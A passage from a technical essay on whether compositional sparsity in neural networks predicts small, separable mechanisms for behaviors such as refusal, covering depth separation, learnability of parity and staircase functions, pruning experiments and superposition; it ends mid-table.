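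The function is also unusually jagged. The version in Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), has a slope of 2^k, so for k = 20 a change of one millionth in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), standard training methods cannot learn such a function, even in networks deep enough to represent it.

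Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that one additional layer can exponentially reduce the width needed to approximate a much gentler function. The function's output depends, to a close approximation, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can square each coordinate in the first, add up the squares, and apply a function of one variable to the total in the second. The width it needs grows polynomially with the number of inputs d. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially with d to bring the error below a fixed level.

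The proof uses Fourier analysis, which describes a function as a sum of waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A first-layer unit responds only to changes along its own weight vector, so all its waves lie along one line. Eldan and Shamir measured the error over a distribution of inputs chosen so that the weighting widens each line into a tube of fixed radius. At high frequencies, the tubes of k units cover only about k·exp(−d) of all directions. The target function is nearly the same in every direction and consists largely of high frequencies, so most of it falls outside the tubes unless k is exponentially large in d.

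The small network in this proof is the kind the five-step forecast describes. One layer measures the length of the input and the next acts on the result. However, depth separations only compare the sizes of networks, and neither proof shows that every small deep network for the function must divide the work this way.

### Classes of functions and single behaviors

The approximation rates describe the hardest function in a class, and a particular function can need far fewer units. For example, one function averages eight inputs and returns zero if the average is negative. Because it has eight inputs and changes slowly, it belongs to the class for which a shallow network may need 100 million units, but a single ReLU unit computes it exactly.

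The rate that applies to a function also depends on the class one puts it in. One of Poggio and colleagues' examples is |x² − y²|. If one treats it as a function of two inputs that does not change too fast, the required network size scales as ε^(−2). If one treats it as a simple polynomial followed by an absolute value, which takes only one input, the size scales as ε^(−1). For an error of 0.01, these rates give 10,000 and 100. One can get the lower figure only by noticing the function's structure.

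A function with a deep graph also doesn't always need a deep network. The parity function extends XOR to d inputs, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are on. A tree of d − 1 XOR gates computes it, but Eldan and Shamir note that a network with one hidden layer of about d units is enough. The first unit switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts their values. Three active inputs give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. This network computes parity by counting the active inputs, and none of its units computes XOR as the gates in the tree do.

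However, if the units can compute only AND, OR and NOT, a network with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many units to compute parity. So whether depth is needed depends on what the units can compute as well as on the function.

Proving that a realistic behavior needs many layers may be out of reach for another reason. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that can be computed efficiently and are not too steep. Proving that networks of polynomial size and a fixed depth of six or more cannot approximate one of these functions would imply a new lower bound on the size of threshold circuits, which are networks of simple on–off units. The proof would have to overcome the natural-proofs barrier, a known obstacle to the usual methods of proving such bounds. The known separations avoid this difficulty because their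 functions are very steep, like Telgarsky's, or need only two hidden layers, like Eldan and Shamir's.

### Why every efficient computation has small parts

Binary trees may seem too special to describe what language models do, but compositional sparsity is a much broader property. Danhofer and colleagues define a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituent functions, each with at most a constant number of inputs. "Polynomially many" means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d³. The graph can be any graph without loops, so several parts may use the output of the same part. If part v has d_v inputs and smoothness r_v, the deep rate becomes a sum over all the parts:

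N_deep = Σ ε^(−d_v / r_v)

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. Poggio's 2025 paper, which lists the language model GPT-5 as its second author, extends the argument to neural networks. The combined proof has six steps:

1. Fix the precision. If the inputs and outputs have a limited number of binary digits, the task is to turn one string of zeros and ones into another.
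2. Take a Turing machine that performs the task. This is an idealized computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. "Efficiently computable" means that the number of steps it takes, T, grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.
3. Write out the machine's history as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each cell of the tape. What a cell holds at the next step depends only on that cell, its two neighbors and whatever the machine is doing there. A small circuit of logic gates can compute each entry from the three above it. The grid has about T² entries, and Danhofer and colleagues cite a more economical construction with about T log T gates.
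4. Split up any gate that has many inputs. A gate that computes the AND of 12 inputs becomes a tree of 11 gates with two inputs each.
5. Replace each gate with a tiny network. The unit max(0, x + y − 1), which was h₂ in the XOR example, computes AND, and 1 − x computes NOT. These two are enough to build any logic circuit.
6. Check the errors. With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the tiny networks make no errors at all. If they are only approximately right, the bound L·K^(L−1)·ε determines how accurate each one has to be.

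The result is a network of polynomial size in which every part has two or three inputs. A program that runs for 1,000 steps becomes a circuit of about 10,000 gates, ignoring constant factors. Poggio and Fraser add that the converse holds for functions that are not too steep, so for these functions compositional sparsity is equivalent to efficient computability.

### A property that every behavior shares

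Language models run in a reasonable amount of time, so the theorem covers everything they do. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, concludes that every function an AI model computes has a compositionally sparse form, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture". These functions include refusing harmful requests, pursuing a goal, agreeing to everything and producing gibberish. That refusal has such a form is therefore no evidence that its mechanism is localized or readable, because a behavior with a diffuse mechanism would have one too.

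The theorem also covers a refusal policy with ten thousand unrelated forbidden topics, which seemed to contradict the first step of the forecast. A program can compare the request with each topic in turn and refuse if one matches. Its circuit consists of small parts, as any circuit does, even though no short list of ideas explains the policy. Encryption algorithms also consist of simple operations, which their designers have published in full but combined so that the output looks random to anyone without the key.

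The definition rules out almost nothing when applied to a single model. Poggio and Fraser note that "polynomially many" requires a sequence of functions with more and more inputs, such as detecting a car in larger and larger images. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens, and for a fixed number of inputs, some polynomial is always large enough to cover however many parts there are. To apply the definition to refusal, one would first have to specify what counts as a correct refusal for prompts of every length.

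In *A Perspective*, Poggio derives a testable prediction for transformers. If each constituent function has at most k inputs, then each row and column of an MLP's weight matrices should need only about k nonzero weights, however wide the layer is. Researchers should be able to delete the other weights with minimal retraining. Poggio finds this consistent with evidence that some large models keep working after researchers remove up to 99% of their weights.

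The prediction goes further than the theorem, because it concerns the trained network. A successful test would provide evidence about how models store what they have learned. It would not distinguish one behavior from another, because the prediction is the same for the weights involved in refusal and in grammar.

### Many graphs for one function

Different sets of parts can compute the same function, as the two XOR networks showed. Between any two steps of a computation, one can insert a reversible operation and undo it in the next step:

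f(g(x)) = f*(g*(x)), where g*(x) = h⁻¹(g(x)) and f*(y) = f(h(y))

Dahmen (2023) observes in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* that a function can have infinitely many compositional forms. Changing the order of operations also changes the parts. There are more than 13 billion ways to arrange 12 inputs in a tree of two-input AND gates, even ignoring the order of each gate's inputs. All of these trees give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate results. Suppose the 12 inputs were conditions that a request must meet before the model answers it. One tree would have a gate for "the first two conditions hold" and another would not, but neither would describe the policy more accurately.

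The circuit from the universality proof is an especially unhelpful graph. Its parts represent what a cell of the tape holds at a given moment. The complete circuit for a refusal policy would contain gates that copy a symbol or update the machine's state, and it might contain no gate that represents harm. A different program for the same policy would produce a different circuit.

Limiting the number of inputs per part does not single out the better graphs. By a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, one can write every continuous function of d inputs using only addition and functions of one input:

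f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q Φ( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q from 0 to 2d and p from 1 to d

For eight inputs, the theorem uses 136 inner functions φ and applies the outer function Φ 17 times. It holds even for functions that suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Dahmen explains that this does not make them easy to approximate, because Φ may be so irregular that approximating it is arbitrarily hard. To rule out such cases, Dahmen counts the total number of inputs across all the parts and limits the steepness of the parts and of the chains of parts that follow them.

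### Quantities that differ between behaviors

Dahmen's approach suggests a good reply to the objection that compositional sparsity is universal. Computer scientists do not stop comparing two sorting algorithms when they learn that both run in polynomial time, because one may still be a thousand times faster. Similarly, every behavior may have some sparse form, but the cheapest form may have fifty parts for one behavior and fifty million for another. A forecast could use several such quantities:

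| Quantity | Example of a low value | Possible consequence of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Check for one forbidden word | A larger circuit |
| Inputs per part | Add up separate considerations | One expensive part that does not break down further |
| Depth | Check many words at once | More layers, or more intermediate steps in writing |
| Reuse of results | Use a result once | Damage to several functions when one part is ablated |

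In the general formula for N_deep, the number of inputs per part has the greatest effect on the number of units needed. Suppose a model's decision to refuse depends on five graded judgments: how dangerous the topic is, how detailed the requested answer would be, what the user seems to intend, who the user is, and what the developer's instructions allow. In the simplest case, each judgment contributes separately to a total, and the total determines the probability of refusal. The model then needs five functions of one input and a sixth that acts on the total. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 60 units. If instead the effect of each judgment depends on all the others in a way that can't be simplified, the model needs one function of five inputs, which may take 100,000 units.

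In the first case, researchers might find five contributions that they can measure and change separately. In the second, they might be able to read the five judgments, but the step that combines them would have no simpler parts. Experiments could settle whether refusal's considerations add up or interact, whereas the question of whether refusal is a composition has only one possible answer.

A single part with many inputs can also dominate the total. If a behavior had 99 two-input parts and one six-input part, the two-input parts would need about 9,900 units altogether and the six-input part would need a million. The theory would then predict a very uneven mechanism, with most of its units devoted to one part.

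These predictions apply only to the smallest network, and even that network might not keep its parts separate. Still, they are falsifiable, unlike the claim that refusal is compositionally sparse.

### Estimating the quantities for refusal

One can count the parts of a method for multiplying because multiplication has an exact definition, but refusal has no such definition. The developer's policy is a written document that leaves many cases to judgment, and the model doesn't always follow it. Researchers could instead define refusal by what the model actually does, which is an exact function. But the only complete description of that function is the model itself, and counting its billions of weights gives a useless estimate of the number of parts.

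They would also have to choose how to measure error. The theorems of Poggio and colleagues bound the largest error on any input. This would be the right standard for a developer worried about disguised requests, but it can't be measured by testing a sample of prompts. The average error is easy to estimate, but it can be low even when the model fails on those requests.

The count also depends on which inputs it starts from. The example above started from five judgments, but a real model receives tokens, and inferring what a user intends from them probably takes most of the computation. If we start from tokens, the count includes much of what the model has learned about language, which nearly all its behaviors share. Starting from judgments would keep the count small enough to be useful, but we would have to assume that the model represents those judgments.

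With these choices made, it is fairly easy to find an upper limit on the number of parts a behavior needs. A small program that reproduces the behavior closely enough shows that the behavior needs no more parts than the program has. A lower limit requires a proof that nothing smaller would work, and the barrier to depth separation suggests that such proofs will be rare for realistic behaviors. Without them, any ranking of behaviors by the number of parts they need is provisional. Refusal, for example, might seem to need more parts than another behavior only because nobody has yet found the program with the fewest parts for it.

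A practical substitute would be to measure how quickly the number of parameters needed rises as the permitted error falls. Poggio and colleagues define the effective dimension of a class of functions as the number D for which an error of ε takes about ε^(−D) parameters. Researchers could estimate a similar number for a single behavior by training networks of increasing size to imitate a model's refusals. If halving the error takes four times as many parameters, D is about 2, and if it takes 32 times as many, D is about 5. They could also limit the number of layers, or the number of inputs to each unit, and see when the imitation starts to fail. To test whether the five judgments interact, they could write prompts that vary them one at a time and in combination.

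None of these measurements requires looking inside the original model, so researchers could make them before deciding whether inspecting it is worth the effort. But each imitating network would have to be trained, and if training missed a small solution that exists, the estimate of D would be too high and the behavior would seem more complicated than it is.

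## What training finds when a task is compositional

The third step of the five-step forecast assumes that training finds a small network. Whether training can find this network depends less on its size than on whether partial progress toward it lowers the error.

### Small circuits that nobody can learn from examples

The most general negative result comes from cryptography. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that small circuits compute. A one-way function is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A likely example is a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, since nobody knows a practical way to construct a file with a given fingerprint.

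Functions that no efficient algorithm can learn can still have a very simple structure. They use a generator that turns a secret key into two new keys, which are assumed to be indistinguishable from random ones by any efficient test. Later work showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function. The function reads its input one bit at a time. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current key and keeps the first new key if the bit is 0 or the second if it is 1. After the last bit, it outputs one bit of the current key. For an input of 100 bits, the computation is one small part repeated 100 times. To anyone without the original key, the outputs look like coin flips, even on inputs they choose. An efficient algorithm that learned to predict the outputs could be used to tell the generator's keys from random ones, which contradicts the assumption about the generator.

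A deep network could represent this function efficiently, so the first two steps of the forecast hold, but the third fails. Danhofer and colleagues therefore treat compositional sparsity as sufficient for efficient representation but not for efficient learning. They add that the theorem describes the worst case and that many kinds of compositional function are learnable. A trained model's refusals are learnable, because training produced them, but training may not have found the most efficient way to produce them.

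Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and in 2026 several related assumptions were shown to be false. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. However, a one-way function only has to resist polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithms are much slower. The exponent in OpenAI's is on the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result brings no comparable speed-up for the wider class of problems known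 as NP, because translating many of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Reversing a function is an NP problem, so the same obstacle should apply to it.

If every NP problem had a polynomial-time algorithm (P = NP), one-way functions would not exist. Whether P = NP was still an open question in December, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that researchers have no good approach to it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist, because their outputs must be hard to reverse in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

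Attacks on real cryptography bear on the assumption less directly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. According to *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), Anthropic also identified an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind quantum-resistant cryptography. These findings weaken particular candidate one-way functions, but the 1986 theorem needs only one function that is truly one-way. The assumption has not been disproved, though there is somewhat less reason to be confident in it than a year earlier.

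### Sparse parity

Gradient descent also fails on a much simpler task than imitating a cipher, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. In the sparse parity problem, each input has n bits, of which only k matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are on. If bits 1, 2 and 4 matter, the input 10110 has label 0, because two of the three are on. The network has to learn which bits matter from the inputs and labels alone.

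A small network can compute parity by counting, so the hard part is finding the right bits. Finding only some of them doesn't help. If a learner has identified bits 1 and 2 but not bit 4, it can predict the label no better than by tossing a coin, because bit 4 is on half the time whatever the values of the first two. If 10 of 30 bits matter, there are about 30 million possible sets of 10, and only the right one gives any advantage.

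The same problem appears in the gradient. If one writes "on" and "off" as −1 and +1, and does the same for the labels, parity becomes multiplication. The target is then χ_S(x), the product of the inputs in the relevant set S. Let f be the network's output, w one of its weights, L half the mean squared error, and E the average over all inputs. Then

∂L/∂w = E[f · ∂f/∂w] − E[χ_S · ∂f/∂w]

Only the last term depends on which bits are relevant. It measures how strongly ∂f/∂w correlates with the target parity. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so ∂f/∂w cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all N candidate parities add up to at most its mean square, so its correlation with a typical candidate is at most about 1/√N of its root-mean-square size. For N = 30 million, that fraction is about 1/5,500. A batch would need tens of millions of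 examples before random variation between batches became as small as this signal.

Earlier work recounted in *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) found that noisy gradient descent on networks of polynomial size can solve the problem efficiently only if k stays fixed as n grows. The examples do contain the answer, because each one is a linear equation about which bits belong to the set, and ordinary elimination solves the equations with little more than n examples. Abbe and colleagues note that gradient descent with small batches could match such methods on a network designed so that its parts imitate the steps of another learning algorithm, but an ordinary network does not start out with that design.

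### Staircase functions

Abbe and colleagues showed that a hard parity can become easy when the target also contains simpler terms. A staircase function with three terms is

S₃(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The term x₁ correlates with a single input, so gradient descent learns it quickly. Once the network represents x₁, it needs only one more input to form x₁x₂, and another to form x₁x₂x₃. At each stage there are at most n inputs to choose from, rather than millions of sets of inputs.

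In their main experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer ReLU network, 40 units wide, on two functions of 30-bit inputs. It learned the ten-term staircase S₁₀ almost perfectly, but when trained on the last term alone, the product of ten inputs, it did no better than guessing. During training on the staircase, the terms appeared in the network's output from shortest to longest.

Both functions take nine multiplications, but the staircase also needs nine additions. Ranking the two tasks by the size of the smallest network, as the forecast does, would therefore suggest that the staircase is harder to learn, when it is actually easier.

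The general condition is that every term with two or more variables must contain another term of the function with exactly one variable fewer. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ fails this condition because it has no terms with two or three variables. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn long staircases whose lower steps are missing, even when another efficient algorithm can.

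For functions that meet the condition, they proved that a suitable network learns in polynomial time. Each unit of this network squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias. If two of those inputs carry features u and v that are always +1 or −1, then

(au + bv)² = a² + b² + 2ab·uv

The bias can cancel a² + b², leaving a multiple of the product uv. A unit can thus combine two simpler features into a more complex one, which a unit in the next layer can build on.

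This would be the readable layout that the forecast predicts, with a named product at each useful unit. However, the proof relies on sparse random connections and on a procedure that trains one unit at a time, layer by layer, while holding the others fixed. The experiment used an ordinary network and ordinary training, but it tracked only the terms in the output, so it provides evidence about the order in which a network learns the terms but not about where it computes them.

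### Functions that only deep networks can represent

Partial progress also matters for depth. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies a task based on the Cantor set. The set is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The network must output "yes" for points in the remaining pieces and "no" for points in the gaps. A deep network can fold the left and right halves on top of each other and process both at once, so it needs only 2n + 1 layers of 10 units. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with n.

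Whether gradient descent can learn the task depends on where the "no" examples lie. If many lie in the large gaps from the early rounds, even a shallow network can classify those correctly. If all of them lie in the tiny gaps from the last round, shallow networks do little better than chance, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that training a deep network also fails.

The reason is the network's state before training. A ReLU network's output consists of straight segments, and its random starting weights determine where the bends are. After many rounds, the total length of the remaining pieces is so small that probably none of them contains a bend. The output is then a straight line across each piece. A straight line has the same average height over the middle third of a piece as over the two outer thirds, so no small change in the weights helps separate "no" from "yes". The gradient is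 therefore zero, and training makes no progress.

For a network with 100 layers of 10 units, their bound implies that with 39 rounds the gradient is zero at the start of training with a probability of at least 99%, even though 79 layers would be enough to classify every point correctly.

In experiments on a two-dimensional version with five rounds, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz spread the "no" examples evenly over the rounds. Wide five-layer networks then reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as they moved more of the examples into the finest gaps. Even the successful networks needed many more parameters than the smallest network that the theory guarantees can do the task.

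Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the pattern is general, meaning that gradient descent cannot train a deep network on a task where shallow networks do no better than chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* proved, under technical conditions, that gradient descent fails on deeper networks if three-layer networks cannot do even slightly better than a trivial guess. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that if deep networks generally could not be trained on functions that shallow ones fail to approximate, then their greater power to approximate functions would have little to do with what they learn in practice.

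The theorem is less restrictive than that, because a shallow network may do slightly better than a trivial guess on a task and still need exponentially many units to get it fully right. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proved that a gradient-based algorithm can learn some functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. Abbe and colleagues point out that the network's connections had to match the circuit it was learning, so much of the answer was supplied in advance. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) identified functions that networks of depth 3 can learn from polynomially many examples, whereas networks of depth 2 need exponentially many. The proof assumes that training reaches a nearly optimal network and does not establish whether gradient descent does.

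### Simple tasks that lead to a composite one

The simpler terms of a staircase are part of the target function itself, but a training set can also provide the intermediate steps as separate tasks. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there is training data for each of its constituent functions. They suggest that language models may benefit similarly from text that works through a problem step by step.

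*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to test how much the simpler tasks matter. Each input has control bits and task bits. Every control bit has its own hidden set of task bits, and no two sets overlap. The label is the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on. A sample is "atomic" if one control bit is on and "composite" if several are.

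In a small example, control bit A goes with task bits 1 and 4, and control bit B with task bits 3 and 6. If the task bits are 101100, the labels are:

| A | B | Task bits that count | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1, 1 | 0 |
| off | on | 1, 0 | 1 |
| on | on | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The composite label is the parity of the two atomic labels, so a network that can solve the atomic tasks only has to compute the parity of its two answers.

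The main experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each atomic task depended on four task bits, so the composite task with all four control bits on depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of this task and the four atomic ones, and 27 of them learned the composite task within two billion samples, most in fewer than 200 million. When they trained on composite samples alone, none of the 40 networks learned the task within two billion samples. Only a fifth of the mixture was composite, so the networks trained on composite samples alone saw five times as many composite examples in the same number of samples.

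The number of possible sets helps explain the difference. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four atomic parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find a parity of 16 bits directly.

If that is right, networks with a second hidden layer should have an advantage. They did, even over a wider network with the same number of parameters:

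| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters | Networks that learned the composite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The networks with two hidden layers also learned much faster. But almost half of the networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task too, even though they have no later layer in which to combine the atomic parities. The atomic samples must also help in some other way, perhaps by showing which 16 of the 64 bits matter. So success on the composite task does not prove that a network computes it from the atomic answers. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is contrived and that many real tasks may not need such a curriculum.

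The frequency of a task in the training data matters too, even for tasks of equal complexity. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained networks on five separate parity tasks, each with three relevant bits. Some tasks were more common than others, and the networks acquired the skills in order of frequency. Let R_k(T) be the strength of skill k after training time T, S its full strength and p_k the frequency of its task. In their model,

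R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + c·exp(−a·p_k·T))

where c depends on the skill's strength at the start, and a is a constant that includes the learning rate and one number fitted to a network trained on a single skill. The strength stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, and a skill whose task is a third as common takes three times as long. With the frequencies in their main experiment, the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times. The predictions matched the networks closely. A theory that looks only at the functions could not have predicted the order, because all five had the same number of parts and inputs per part.

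### Pruning the trained networks

Michaud and colleagues then tested whether the skills their networks had learned were in separate parts of the network. They used six control bits and two families of tasks. One family was tasks 0, 1 and 2 and their composite, and the other was tasks 3, 4 and 5 and theirs. The families shared no relevant task bits, so a network could have used separate neurons for each. Instead, the trained network's connections looked dense, with no obvious structure.

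To test whether the two composite skills were separate, the researchers tried to remove the second while keeping the first. They ablated each hidden neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the first composite task changed, and then deleted neurons starting with those that changed it least. Accuracy on the first task soon fell, but 1,000 more training steps on that task restored it even after heavy pruning. Since 1,000 steps on composite samples are far too few to learn the task from scratch, much of the mechanism must have survived.

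Each network was pruned as far as possible while 98% accuracy on the first composite task could still be restored. In many networks, a little training then partly restored the second skill as well, so the neurons kept for the first skill had also preserved some of the second. Some neurons mattered for tasks in both families.

Entanglement varied widely between networks trained on the same tasks. Michaud and colleagues tried five widths and five random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. In some networks, pruning for the first skill permanently removed the second, and in others it did not. A forecast based on the task alone could at most predict how often training produces separate skills, not whether a particular network will have them.

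Michaud and colleagues could make the first skill more compact by training further with a group-sparsity penalty:

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g), summed over all neurons g

The penalty is lower when all the weights of some neurons are zero, so it favors networks that use fewer neurons. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, the researchers could prune the network harder without losing the first skill, but no level of pruning restored the second. This extra training used only the first composite task. It concentrated one skill and erased the other, rather than arranging both in separate parts of the network. Some of the erasure may also have come from training for so long without examples of the second skill.

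These experiments show that a network can learn a compositional task without giving each skill its own neurons. They do not rule out separation by direction, because deleting neurons that two skills share would damage both even if the skills had separate directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might have separated the skills better.

### Evidence from larger networks

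Pruning also shows that a trained network can be much larger than a task requires. Michaud and colleagues started with a handwritten-digit classifier that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons. They pruned it to recognize only even digits, retraining it to recover lost accuracy, and consistently got networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that were still 97% accurate. Training small networks from scratch did not reliably produce networks this compact and accurate, and neither did training them to imitate the large one.

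The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and the task of predicting Python code. Removing the components that seemed to matter least for this task worked better at first than removing components at random, but after further training the difference almost vanished. In one comparison, the model with targeted pruning returned to the original error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model reached 1.301. If predicting Python had depended on a small set of neurons, deleting neurons at random should have done more lasting harm.

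This is weaker evidence of entanglement than the parity experiments. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so they did not measure whether other skills survived. Predicting code also draws on much of what a language model has learned, so it is a poor example of a narrow skill. Finally, they ranked components by a quick estimate of the effect of removing them. The logarithms of the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the "targeted" choice of dimensions was close to random.

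In Xu's 2026 comparison, three language models relied on different kinds of attention heads to identify indirect objects. This is consistent with the idea that the same task can lead to different layouts at larger scale, but the models also differed in architecture and training data. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers would need to train several large models that differ only in random seed and test the same behavior in each.

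## Why saving neurons can spread a mechanism out

The skills in Michaud and colleagues' parity networks often shared neurons, even when they depended on different inputs. The fourth step of the five-step forecast assumes that the network that uses the fewest resources keeps its parts separate. If the resource is neurons, this is false for a network that has to perform many small functions but rarely needs more than a few at once, because it can save neurons by letting its features overlap.

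### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features. One solution places their directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then applying a ReLU.

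| Active features | Activation | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Interference is the part of a reading that comes from other features. With one active feature, the ReLU removes all of it. With two, each feature appears at half its strength, and with three, all three cancel completely.

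Superposition reduces error when features are rare, because they are then seldom active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.03% of inputs. Giving two features a neuron each and always guessing the average value of the third then produces an average squared error about 65 times as large as using overlapping directions. But if each feature is active half the time, the overlapping layout has more than twice the error of the separate one.

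In this layout, the first neuron responds to all three features. Ablating it erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter. Ablating the direction v₁ has the same effect, because v₁ lies along that neuron's axis. Removing a direction can therefore weaken other features too, but this side effect shrinks with the square of the overlap. If two directions have an overlap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, removing one weakens the other by 1%.

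In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such layouts. Their toy model, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reused as a test case, squeezes a list of features x through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When the features were rare enough, the model learned to store them in superposition. For some sizes, the directions formed regular polygons. The work popularized superposition as an explanation for why single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things.

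### Computing with overlapping features

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. A language model also has to combine them, for example to detect that a user is asking about a weapon and wants instructions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies the simplest task of this kind. There are m features, each on or off, with at most s on at once, and the network has to compute the AND of every pair.

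The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair of features, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), like the unit h₂ in the XOR example. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it switches on when at least two features in its subset are on. They find the AND of a pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features.

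Suppose that each neuron has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature, and that features 1, 2 and 3 are on. The average readings are:

| Pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

The reading for features 1 and 4 is not exactly zero because some neurons connected to both are also connected to feature 2 or 3. A threshold of one half still separates the cases. With 10,000 neurons, about 25 are connected to any given pair, and each neuron takes part in about 1,225 pairs.

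Every neuron in this network serves more than one function. But each pair's function uses only 25 neurons, and ablating them would have little effect on most other pairs, which share few of them. The damage would be greater for a behavior that depends on many pairs. Removing the neurons for 100 unrelated pairs, for example, would take out more than a fifth of the network.

Hänni and colleagues call a feature linearly represented with interference ε if a fixed weighted sum of the activations stays within ε of the feature's correct value on every allowed input. They proved that, for a fixed s, the number of neurons needed to represent all the pairs this way grows only as a power of log m. Their formula is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², which for 1,000 features exceeds five million even before dividing by ε², so the guarantee saves neurons only for much larger m. If the inputs are themselves in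 superposition, about √m neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a deep circuit with m gates per layer, the figure is about m^(2/3), because the network needs extra layers to clean up the interference before it accumulates.

### How many neurons are necessary

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered a network that must compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with the inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. Their construction assigns each output a small random set of neurons, called its code. The network routes both inputs of an AND to the neurons in its code, where their signals add up and a ReLU removes the cases where only one input is on. Features that appear in many outputs would cause too much interference, so the construction handles them separately.

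The lower bound comes from counting bits. The weights must specify which pairs the network computes and in what order, and describing such a list takes about m′ log m′ bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about m′ log m′ parameters. A layer of n neurons connected to n others has n² weights, so n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and a version of it holds for networks that make errors on some inputs.

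For a million ANDs, leaving constants aside and taking logarithms to base 2, the bounds are:

| | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
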